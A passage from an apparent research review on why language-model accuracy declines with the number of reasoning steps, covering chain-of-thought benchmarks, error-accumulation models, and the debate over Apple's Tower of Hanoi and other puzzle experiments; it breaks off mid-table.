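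The prediction about mathematics held. CoT raised scores on GSM8K and MATH by 54 to 68 percentage points in all three models. It did no harm on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, where scores changed by 0 to 4.6 points. An early draft wrongly reported large losses on those two benchmarks because the scoring program took the first standalone letter from A to D in a reply as the model's answer. When a chain discussed each option in turn, that letter was usually A.

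Kurtulush then sorted the problems by number of steps. For GSM8K, this was the number of calculations in the reference solution, and for MATH it was an estimate based on the number of equations. These are the results for the 32B model, in per cent:

| Steps | MATH items | Direct | CoT | GSM8K items | Direct | CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 231 | 45.5 | 88.3 | 48 | 54.2 | 97.9 |
| 2–3 | 336 | 31.0 | 88.4 | 444 | 53.8 | 94.8 |
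| 4–6 | 175 | 21.7 | 85.1 | 294 | 18.0 | 91.5 |
| 7 or more | 52 | 15.4 | 82.7 | 14 | 7.1 | 92.9 |

The model loses two thirds of its accuracy on MATH and seven eighths on GSM8K with direct prompting, but about five points on each with CoT. The other two models show the same pattern on MATH. This is stronger evidence that CoT flattens the decline than any comparison between different models, because the same model answered the same problems both ways.

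The study also reports a decline with depth on HumanEval, but those figures are probably wrong. They imply that the 32B model solved only about 16% of the problems with direct prompting. Kurtulush traced that score in an earlier draft to a scoring fault and corrected it to 62.2%, but the breakdown by depth still seems to use the old results.

Even for mathematics, the sorting by depth is rough. By Palandye and colleagues' count, a sample of 800 GSM8K problems should include about 38 with seven or more steps, but Kurtulush's method gave 14. Neither count measures serial depth. For example, a shopping problem with four kinds of item might need seven calculations: four multiplications and three additions. But the multiplications don't depend on each other, and two of the additions can be done at the same time, so the depth is only three.

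The direct condition may exaggerate the decline because it limited replies to 32 tokens on GSM8K and 64 on MATH. Ariel and colleagues found that models often start working a problem out even when told to give only the answer. A model that did so here would have had room to finish a short calculation but not a long one, so the limit could lower accuracy on the longer problems. Kurtulush replies that models scored well on MMLU and ARC-Challenge within 32 tokens, but those questions take only a single letter to answer.

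The models may also have seen many of these problems in training. Kurtulush repeated the GSM8K test after changing the names and numbers in the problems, and CoT still raised scores by 60 to 65 points. The models were therefore unlikely to be just recalling answers, though they could have recognised familiar types of solution.

There are few problems in the longest group, and even those are not very long. The 92.9% on GSM8K is 13 correct out of 14, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 69% to 99%. A flat curve up to seven steps is also weak evidence about much longer chains. If a model got each step right 99% of the time, it would solve 93% of seven-step problems but only 37% of 100-step problems.

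The hypotheses are based on a theorem that Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024. It shows that a transformer with a given number of layers must fail at long enough chains of dependent functions if it answers directly. But Kurtulush calculates that, for the 7B model, the theorem guarantees failure only on prompts whose length is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits, so it can't explain the decline on GSM8K with direct prompting. The experiment also doesn't show that CoT helped by letting the model read back its results, since CoT gave it far more computation as well.

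### Why generated chains gave a different result

In *Beyond Accuracy*, all the models wrote out their steps, yet most began to fail at five or six chained operations, and none solved a chain of 12. The two studies differ in several ways that could matter:

| | Kurtulush | *Beyond Accuracy* |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Word problems and competition mathematics | Generated arithmetic expressions |
| Meaning of "seven steps" | Seven calculations or equations in a solution | Seven operations, each using the previous result |
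| Intermediate numbers | As they occur in the benchmark | Up to 500,000 |
| Largest model | 32 billion parameters | 671 billion parameters |
| Output limit with CoT | 2,048 tokens | None reported |
| Problems per level | 14 to 444 | 50 reported, probably about four |

Model strength is an unlikely explanation, because DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 235B are much larger than anything Kurtulush tested and they failed on the longer chains too. Sample size could shift where the drop appears by a step or two, but it can't explain the repeated failures after the drop.

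The studies' different definitions of a step probably explain more of their disagreement. If many of the seven-calculation problems in GSM8K have a serial depth of only three or four, the studies hardly conflict, because the models in *Beyond Accuracy* were also nearly always right at that depth.

The size of the numbers could matter as much as depth. In Liu and Ran's word problems, extra operations reduced Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy far more when the numbers were long. The running results in *Beyond Accuracy* can also become long, so the models tested there may have failed at the arithmetic rather than at keeping the chain going. An undisclosed output limit or a fault in the scoring could have had a similar effect.

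One experiment could separate these explanations. A program would generate chains of 1 to 50 dependent operations and present each as both a bare expression and a short story. In one version every intermediate result would stay below 100, and in another the results would grow. Each model would answer 100 problems at every length, with direct prompting and with CoT, and the output limit would rise with chain length. The researchers would count unfinished answers separately.

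If accuracy with CoT still fell at five or six steps with small numbers in both formats, chain length would be the likely cause. If it fell early only with larger numbers, the cause would be arithmetic. If it fell early only in the bare expressions, the best explanation would be the models' familiarity with word problems. The longest chains would also show whether accuracy that is flat at seven steps is still flat at 50.

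### How many tokens a problem needs

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Reasoning About Reasoning* that for some problems the chain of thought has to grow at least in proportion to the input, so the output limit has to rise with the length of the problem. They used a simplified model of a transformer in which only a fixed amount of information from the earlier text can reach each new token.

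One of these problems is majority, which means deciding whether a string of ones and zeros contains more ones than zeros. If the chain of thought is much shorter than the string, it is possible to construct two strings with different answers that give the model exactly the same information at every step. The model will write the same chain and reach the same answer for both, so it must get one wrong. Tomlinson and colleagues proved similar results for deciding whether two numbers in a list can be added to the last one to give a multiple of a given number, and whether a route exists between two points in a network.

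They then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on inputs ranging in size from 5 to 101, with 500 questions for each problem and size. With built-in reasoning off and no request for steps, accuracy soon fell to chance as inputs grew. With reasoning on, accuracy was nearly perfect at every effort setting, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly linearly with input size.

The researchers then switched the built-in reasoning off again and asked for a visible chain of thought with an exact number of words. On the number-matching and network problems, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the accuracy lost on the larger inputs. With 200 words, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect even at size 101. A fixed limit can therefore cause a performance cliff by itself, and raising the limit moves the cliff to larger inputs.

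On majority, by contrast, GPT-5.2 did poorly with a visible chain of thought, even with no word limit and an explicit instruction to count the ones step by step. It often refused to count that way or jumped straight to a wrong total. It was nearly perfect with its built-in reasoning on, so it was capable of solving the problem. The theorems leave open this kind of failure, in which a short, easy sequence of steps exists but the model doesn't write it. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 reasoning tokens on the largest majority problems and was still right only about 75% of the time.

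The proofs concern a simplified model and describe how fast the required number of tokens grows, not the exact number. They also don't imply that every long input needs a long chain. Tomlinson and colleagues show this with pointer chasing, in which each entry in a list gives the position of the next one to read. Following k links takes only k tokens in their model, however long the list is. By that measure, a chain of five or six operations needs very little text, so a lack of tokens could explain the early failures in *Beyond Accuracy* only if the token limit was very tight.

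### When more steps make things worse

Giving a model more room doesn't mean that it should use all of it. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, argue that there is a best number of steps for a given problem. They treat answering as a choice among N possible answers, and a chain of thought as a series of smaller choices that lead to the same place. From general assumptions about how neural networks learn, they derive that the error grows as a power of the number of options. For n equal steps, the total error is then at most proportional to

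n × N^(2/(d × n))

where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the input.

In an invented case with d = 2 and 81 possible answers, a direct answer gives 1 × 81 = 81. Two choices among nine options give 2 × 9 = 18, and four choices among three give 4 × 3 = 12. With more than four steps, the product rises again, to about 13.9 with eight steps and 21.1 with 16. Each step is easier, but there are more chances to make a mistake.

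The formula reaches its minimum when the number of steps is (2/d) × ln N. If a problem needs twice as many choices, N is squared, so the best chain is twice as long and the limit on its error also doubles. In this theory, then, even an ideal chain of thought slows the decline with depth but isn't guaranteed to stop it. The theory describes a gradual decline and gives no reason to expect a cliff.

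Small transformers trained on artificial tasks behaved much as the theory predicts. The evidence from full-size models is weaker. Nadgir and colleagues varied the instructions to get shorter and longer chains from Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K and MATH-500, and from DeepSeek-V3 on problems from a US mathematics competition. Errors were usually lowest at an intermediate length. But instructions can change more than length, and the researchers chose the grouping of competition problems that gave the clearest pattern. Even with that grouping, the hardest problems had no clear best length. The researchers say these tests don't prove that an optimum exists.

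Long reasoning does worst on some questions about what people believe. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* tests models on stories in which characters move an object and leave the room. An order-0 question asks where the object is. An order-1 question asks where one character thinks it is, and each further order adds another character's belief about that belief. These are the accuracies for two pairs of models, in per cent:

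| Order | DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.9 | 98.8 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 65.0 | 76.2 | 62.9 | 77.5 |
| 2 | 60.0 | 50.8 | 54.6 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 63.3 | 29.2 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| 4 | 60.8 | 19.6 | 40.4 | 44.6 |

DeepSeek-R1 falls steadily to 19.6%, while DeepSeek-V3 hardly changes after order 1, but these are separately trained models. Qwen3-32B is one model tested with reasoning on and off. Reasoning helps it a great deal at order 3, but the small advantage at order 4 could be due to chance. In the smaller Qwen3-8B, reasoning lowered accuracy at order 4 from 36.7% to 20.8%.

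More reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. Across all five orders, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. Qwen3-8B scored 48.1% with reasoning, but 70.6% when the researchers cut its reasoning off at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. They argue that a model can't easily check intermediate conclusions about beliefs, so long deliberation adds noise and can replace a correct first answer. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 54.9% to 69.1% when they removed the multiple-choice options, which suggests that it had been justifying options instead of following the story.

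The limit on output length is a simpler explanation for at least some of the failures. The researchers limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is about 8,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so many of them may be chains that hit the limit before reaching an answer. That would also explain why Qwen3-8B did so much better when it had to answer after 1,500 tokens. Repeating the test with a limit of, say, 32,000 tokens would show how much of the drop at order 4 remains.

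## Why does accuracy fall so sharply?

The simplest explanation for a performance cliff is that small errors add up, but this accounts only for a gradual decline. A model with a small chance of going wrong at every step will almost certainly make a mistake somewhere in a long enough task, so accuracy falls with length. Many measured curves instead stay flat for a while and then drop much faster. For that to happen, either each step must become less reliable as the task grows, or something else must stop the model from finishing correctly.

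### A constant chance of error

Suppose a model does each step correctly with probability p, given that the earlier steps were correct, and that p is the same at every step. Then

accuracy after N steps = pᴺ

Setting this equal to a chosen success level s and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

horizon = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Per-step accuracy | Steps at 80% success | At 50% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
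| 95% | 4 | 14 | 31 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 | 160 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 | 1,609 |

The three curves have the same shape and differ only in scale. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures the width of a drop as the number of steps between 80% and 20% success, divided by the number of steps at which success is 50%. In the middle row that is (160 − 22) / 69 = 2.0. It is also 2.0 for every other value of p, so a constant error rate can't produce a narrower drop.

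GPT-4o Mini's drop between four and five chained operations in *Beyond Accuracy* is far narrower, at most about 0.2 wide. Chance explains this poorly, even if the researchers used only four problems at each length. If the model were equally accurate at every step, the best-fitting accuracy would be about 78% per step, and the model's exact record on chains of one to 12 steps would then occur about three times in ten million.

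The formula also assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) gives this some support. On arithmetic procedures, models scored about 43 points lower on average at 95 steps than at five, and they almost never corrected a wrong answer after giving it, though they may have corrected mistakes earlier in their working.

Some critics of language models apply the same formula to every token, which implies that any long text will almost certainly go wrong. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant parts of the text, and that the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. So N should be the number of steps where a model can really go wrong, which may be far smaller than the number of tokens it writes.

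### Small gains and long horizons

Raising p from 99% to 99.9% would look like a tiny improvement on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that short benchmarks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

Researchers tested how long models can keep going on a task that needs no planning. Each model received a dictionary of five-letter English words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model got one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and gave the new total without writing any steps. The previous totals stayed in the conversation, so the model never had to redo earlier additions.

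Of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15. A model with a constant per-step accuracy of 95% would fall below 50% at roughly the same point, but Qwen3-32B's first-turn accuracy was much higher than that, so the models were becoming less reliable as they went along.

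To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as more errors were inserted, even for the large models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model tends to make more mistakes when the history contains its own earlier ones. Qwen3 models with built-in reasoning switched on did not show the effect.

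Self-conditioning can't explain a cliff by itself. Sinha and colleagues count a task as solved only if the model makes no mistakes, so nothing that happens after the first mistake changes the score. The score curve gets steeper only if accuracy falls while the history is still correct, as it did in the smaller models.

In a second experiment, models received all the words at once, and the researchers searched for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even the largest ordinary models managed at most about six words. Among the reasoning models, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If each model's error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 9,750 steps and Gemini about one in 540. These results don't measure serial depth, because a model can add the numbers in any order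 or in groups.

### All-or-nothing scoring

An answer usually counts as correct only if every part of it is right, which can make a gradual change look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo studied this effect in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), which examines the claim that some abilities appear abruptly as models get larger.

Suppose five models of increasing size get each digit of a five-digit answer right 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The average number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2.5 to 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. But the share of completely correct answers rises from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%, which looks like an ability that appears only in the larger models.

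Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance on the longer answers jumped in the larger models when they scored whole answers, but the same outputs showed smooth improvement with model size when they counted the edits needed to correct each answer. With more test problems, even the small models scored slightly above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as pᴺ predicts. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

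All-or-nothing scoring also affects how accuracy changes with problem length, as in the family-tree test described earlier. But if the error rate per step is constant, this scoring makes accuracy fall no more steeply than pᴺ, where p is the chance of getting each step right and N is the number of steps. That can't produce a long flat stretch followed by a cliff. Partial credit would show how much of the work was right, but that is little help to someone who needs the correct total. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that smoother measures remove some but not all of the jumps in accuracy that appear as model size increases.

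### Three tasks from five to 50 steps

*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* fits pᴺ directly to accuracy curves. Its 6,000 trials cover five models and three tasks, with 40 trials at each of ten lengths from five to 50 steps. In the first task, the model rotates and shifts the contents of a three-by-three grid. In the second, it updates seven variables that must always hold different digits. In the third, it tracks alliances and rivalries among ten agents, and each new relationship can imply others. The models wrote out their state after each step. These are the fitted per-step accuracies, in per cent:

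| Model | Grid | Variables | Alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.9 | 98.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.0 | 95.0 | 73.6 |
| DeepSeek | 92.4 | 95.5 | 68.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.4 | 76.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.8 | 63.4 | 50.0 |

(The fit could not go below 50%, so the two lowest values mean only that the models almost never succeeded.)

The researchers report that the formula fits all three tasks. For Claude, the strongest model overall, the fit can be checked against the observed accuracies, with the fitted values in brackets:

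| Task | 5 steps | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 57.5% (69%) | 25.0% (48%) | 7.5% (23%) | 10.0% (3%) |
| Variables | 97.5% (94%) | 90.0% (88%) | 67.5% (77%) | 55.0% (52%) |
| Alliances | 35.0% (48%) | 5.0% (23%) | 0.0% (5%) | 5.0% (0.1%) |

A constant error rate describes the variables task well. On the grid, accuracy falls faster at first than a constant error rate predicts, then levels off. The fit is even worse for DeepSeek on the variables task, where accuracy was 37.5% at five steps and 52.5% at 20. A horizontal line at DeepSeek's average would fit those results better than pᴺ.

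On the alliances task, all five models' accuracy collapsed early. Only Claude got any answers right at ten steps, and 1,953 of the 2,000 attempts failed. One likely reason is that the steps get bigger. As relationships accumulate, each new one can affect more pairs of agents, and the models' responses grew from about 26 tokens per step at five steps to 39 at ten and 86 at 50. Responses on the grid task stayed between about 30 and 37 tokens per step. If the steps on the alliances task keep getting harder, a formula with the same p at every step shouldn't fit the results.

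The researchers suggest that the collapse reflects a limit of the transformer architecture, partly because changing the prompt hardly helped. They tested several prompts on Claude, each with 20 problems of 15 steps. The standard prompt scored zero, as did versions that required Claude to restate all the relationships after every step, follow a strict output format, or state the rules explicitly. A version that labelled each agent's position scored 20%. The sample is small enough that the true figure could be anywhere from 8% to 42%, but labels alone shouldn't overcome an architectural limit.

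The scores of zero are also odd, because guessing should sometimes succeed. The final question, how one agent regards another, seems to have only a few possible answers. The scoring may have required more than that one answer, or a formatting problem may have caused some of the failures.

Across the benchmark, 14.5% of correct final answers followed a trace that had already departed from the right sequence of states. For Claude, the share was 8% on the variables and 56% on the alliances, though the 56% is only about 14 of 25 answers. Such answers raise the tail of an accuracy curve without showing that the model can carry out the steps.

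The benchmark's main limitation is that it includes no reasoning models, because the researchers could not access them in time. Reasoning models did far better than ordinary ones in Sinha and colleagues' single-turn test, and the early collapse might well come at a different point for them.

### Curves that are steeper than a constant rate allows

Averaging over problems of unequal difficulty can make accuracy fall more gradually as the number of steps grows, which may have happened on the grid task. Suppose a model has a per-step accuracy of 99% on half of its problems and 80% on the other half. Its average accuracy is 51% at ten steps and 33% at 40, because nearly all its successes at 40 steps come from the easier half. If per-step accuracy were the same on every problem, a model that scored 51% at ten steps would score only 7% at 40.

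This matters for claims about AI agents, which carry out long tasks by using tools. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a constant failure rate as a baseline, under which doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Researchers later found flatter curves and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that flatter curves can't establish this, because a mixture of constant failure rates can produce the same shape. But mixing can only flatten the decline, so if a curve is steeper than pᴺ, some steps must be less reliable in longer tasks.

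Hou and colleagues gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models repetitive tasks, such as replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet. They rejected a constant error rate for all 19 combinations of model and task because accuracy fell too steeply, with widths of 0.61 to 1.55 instead of 2.0. Accuracy fell to 50% at lengths of 7 to 344 positions, far too short for the models to have run out of context. However, each prompt held ten problems, so the models processed about ten times as much text as those lengths suggest.

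Splitting a task into parts also tests whether p is constant. If it is, doing two halves separately gives the same overall accuracy as doing the whole at once, because pᴺ is the product of the accuracies on the two halves. Hou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro multiply strings of quantum-mechanical symbols. Its 50% horizon rose from about 80 symbols to 136 when they split the strings into two parts, and to 155 with three. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited less reliably because it often made mistakes when recombining the parts.

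Zhao measured the change in per-step accuracy more directly, in four experiments with two reasoning models, by posing the same problem at two lengths and comparing accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on those steps in every experiment. Much of the drop came from the longer lists in the longer version's prompt, so the amount of material to search seems to matter as well as the number of operations.

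Reasoning models can show the same pattern even when they are nearly always right. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026), their error rate on a test of equivalence relations rose from about 0.04% at depth three to 0.78% at depth seven. A constant error rate per step would have raised it to only about 0.09%.

Other evidence is less clear. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) found that a constant failure rate per step was the best fit for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, while the rest had a threshold or cliff. On a task that required following a hidden chain with tool calls, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time at eight steps but 13% at 16, where a constant rate would predict 76%. Mittal also reports that per-step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. But these figures include steps after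 the first mistake, so they don't show that runs that were still correct became more likely to fail.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that some agents failed faster than pᴺ predicts and suggests that they persisted in their errors instead of recovering. Failure to recover can't explain this, because pᴺ is already the success rate with no recovery from errors. On average, the ten models' success rate fell more slowly than pᴺ, from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on tasks about four times as long, where pᴺ would give 34%.

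### Small errors that cross a threshold

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (2026), Raju and Netrapalli propose a reason why accuracy stays flat at first and then falls steeply. At each step of a task like addition, a model needs to attend to only a few tokens, such as two digits and a carry. In their account, it also gives a little attention to irrelevant tokens, and these small errors accumulate as the text gets longer. The model outputs whichever token is closest to its internal result, so its output stays correct until the accumulated error is large enough that a wrong token is closer.

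The accumulated error has a size and a direction. Raju and Netrapalli assume that it can point in q independent directions, roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens. In each direction it is a random number from a normal distribution, with a spread proportional to the length of the task, c. The model answers correctly if the total error stays below a fixed threshold. A second parameter, r, measures the noise relative to that threshold. These assumptions give

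accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here γ(s, x) is the integral of tˢ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from 0 to x, and Γ(s) is the same integral from 0 to infinity, so the ratio always lies between 0 and 1. For q = 2 the formula becomes much simpler:

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

With r = 0.0001, this gives the middle column below. The last column uses a constant error rate chosen to match the middle column at length 100.

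| Length c | Threshold model | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100.0% | 89.2% |
| 50 | 98.2% | 79.5% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 200 | 22.1% | 40.0% |
| 400 | 6.1% | 16.0% |

The threshold model has a width of about 1.1 when q = 2, well within the range that Hou and colleagues observed. Long horizons are also harder to reach under this model. Making the 50% horizon ten times longer requires a 100-fold reduction in r, whereas with a constant error rate a tenfold reduction in errors is enough.

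In the formula, accuracy falls more slowly at long lengths. When x is small, e⁻ᵗ is close to 1 over the whole integral, so γ(s, x) is approximately xˢ/s. Substituting s = q/2 and x = q/(2rc²) makes accuracy proportional to (1/c²)^(q/2), or c^(−q). For q = 2, doubling the length therefore cuts accuracy to about a quarter, as it does between 200 and 400 in the table. The paper's main text gives an exponent twice as large, but its appendix is consistent with c^(−q).

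Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning on. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of multiplications and additions, choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum, solving the Tower of Hanoi, adding decimal numbers with and without a prescribed method, adding binary numbers, and multiplying by 7,869. The formula fitted most of the curves well.

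The Tower of Hanoi test used a puzzle from Apple's disputed experiments on reasoning models. A solver moves disks between three towers one at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Raju and Netrapalli asked for only the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle and relabelled the disks at random so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. The prompt gave a rule for working out each move from its number. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. The fitted curves fall to 50% accuracy at about 37 moves for DeepSeek R1, 69 for Gemini Flash and 130 for Gemini Pro. Since the models didn't have to work out a strategy, Raju and Netrapalli attribute the collapse to accumulated small errors rather than a failure of reasoning.

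Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition varied erratically with the number of digits and did not fit the formula at all. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. They wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and made the model split the numbers into digits, pair them and carry in a fixed order. With that prompt, its results followed the formula.

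They also used the theory to improve accuracy. For multiplication, they had Gemini Flash rewrite each number as a polynomial, which labeled every digit with its position. The fitted 50% horizon rose from about 8 digits to 17, compared with 12 for Gemini Pro under the ordinary prompt. Labels should help if the model has trouble finding the right digit. But the new prompt also prescribed a different procedure and told the model to check its conversions carefully, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

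The formula's good fit isn't strong evidence for the mechanism. The experiments measured the models' answers, not their attention. The formula fits equally well if the spread of the errors grows with the square root of c, as it would if the individual errors were unrelated. The parameter q is also hard to interpret as a number of plausible wrong tokens, because it was 13.9 for Gemini Flash and 1.0 for Gemini Pro on the chain of multiplications and additions. Hou and colleagues fitted four other formulas with a flat stretch and a fall, and all four described their data about equally well. These experiments do establish that the curves have this shape on many repetitive tasks.

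### Telling the explanations apart

The possible causes predict different curves and different remedies:

| Explanation | Shape of the curve | What should move the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Constant error rate | Smooth decline from the first step, width 2.0 | Higher per-step accuracy |
| Accumulated noise crossing a threshold | Flat, then a steep but continuous fall | Splitting the task, or labelling its parts |
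| Change of strategy | Sudden falls and recoveries at irregular lengths | Prescribing one method |
| Output limit | Very steep fall where answers stop fitting | A higher limit |
| Architectural limit | Fall at a similar length in all models of the same design | Written steps, outside tools or a new design |

For reasoning models on repetitive tasks, the evidence favours something like the threshold model over a constant error rate, because accuracy falls over too narrow a range to fit a constant rate and splitting the task helps. A constant rate still describes Claude's results on the variables task reasonably well.

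The threshold model still doesn't fully explain the sharpest cliffs. The steepest curve that Raju and Netrapalli fitted, with q of about 14, has a width of about 0.33, and GPT-4o Mini's drop in accuracy between four and five steps is narrower. The possible causes raised earlier (too few problems at each length, large intermediate results or an output limit) could account for the extra sharpness.

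A change of strategy best explains curves that fall and rise again. GPT-4o Mini's isolated success at counting 100 repeated terms, possibly a guess, might be another example.

The case for an architectural limit is strongest for direct answers, where a fixed number of layers must do all the computation. When models write out their steps, the point where accuracy drops varies too much between tasks and models for such a limit to explain it. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of 16 models stayed at or near 100% through 64 steps of simple "if A, then B" logic, and the ordinary instruction-tuned models still solved all their problems at 128 steps. These results also count against the claim in *Beyond Accuracy* that transformers lack the working memory for 30 products, since the models that stayed accurate have no separate registers either.

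## Did the puzzle experiments show a collapse of reasoning?

The best-known claim that reasoning models break down on hard problems comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025). They gave models four kinds of puzzle in increasing sizes, and accuracy fell to zero on all four kinds as the puzzles grew. Critics blamed the limit on output length, puzzles that had no solution, and the ban on tools, but each of these explains only part of the results. Later experiments suggest that the puzzles test both finding a plan and carrying it out without error, and that the balance between the two differs from puzzle to puzzle.

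### Why Apple turned to puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues first used standard mathematics benchmarks to compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its built-in reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Both models in each pair could use the same total number of tokens on a problem. Non-reasoning models write shorter answers, so they could make more attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right.

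On MATH-500, the two models in each pair scored about the same. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 problems of AIME, a US mathematics competition, and their lead was larger on the 2025 problems. One explanation is that reasoning helps more when problems are harder. But people scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, while the models scored lower, so some of the 2024 problems may have leaked into the training data. The researchers couldn't tell these explanations apart with a fixed set of published problems.

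With puzzles, the researchers could choose the size and have a program check every move. Familiarity was still a problem, though, because solutions to one of the four puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, are widely available online.

### Four puzzles in growing sizes

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 or 9 disks |
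| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat | 11 for three pairs | About 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack | Grows roughly in line with n | 30 blocks or fewer |

(In River Crossing, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.)

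The researchers analysed 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, with an output limit of 64,000 tokens. An answer could use more moves than necessary, but a single illegal move made it wrong. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek reasoning model.

Shojaee and colleagues describe three regimes. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. On large puzzles, both kinds scored zero. Built-in reasoning therefore moved the performance cliff to larger puzzles without removing it. In the version published at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, they report the same three regimes and add a third pair of models, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B.

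As puzzles grew, the models wrote more reasoning tokens, but close to the size at which accuracy collapsed they unexpectedly began to write fewer, mostly with plenty of their token budget left. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues see this as a basic limit on how well such models can use extra computation.

The researchers also extracted the candidate solutions from Claude's traces and checked them. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, correct solutions tended to come late, after many wrong ones. On the hardest puzzles, the traces contained no correct solutions. In one printed trace, for a Tower of Hanoi with two disks, Claude finds the three-move solution and then goes over it six more times. At least some of this "overthinking" may come from the prompt, whose description of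 the goal appears to be incomplete.

### What happened when the prompt contained an algorithm

When Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt, accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping still collapsed at about the same sizes as without it. This result surprised them most, because following a method should be much easier than discovering one. They concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps as well as finding them.

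Including the algorithm in the prompt may not have helped with the Tower of Hanoi because the models already knew it. Shojaee and colleagues respond that Checker Jumping is much less familiar and gave the same result. But the Checker Jumping test doesn't isolate execution, because its algorithm doesn't determine every move, as the Tower of Hanoi algorithm does. It tries each possible move in turn and backs up at dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search for the right moves.

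The Tower of Hanoi result is therefore the better evidence of trouble with execution. Raju and Netrapalli's experiment supports this interpretation, because accuracy also collapsed when the prompt gave a rule for every move.

### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, argues that the experiments measured limits on output rather than reasoning. Whether a complete Tower of Hanoi answer fits in the token budget depends on how many tokens each move takes. Lawsen first gave five, then corrected this to ten after checking with OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimate about eight.

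| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 5 per move | At 8 | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 1,275 | 2,040 | 2,550 |
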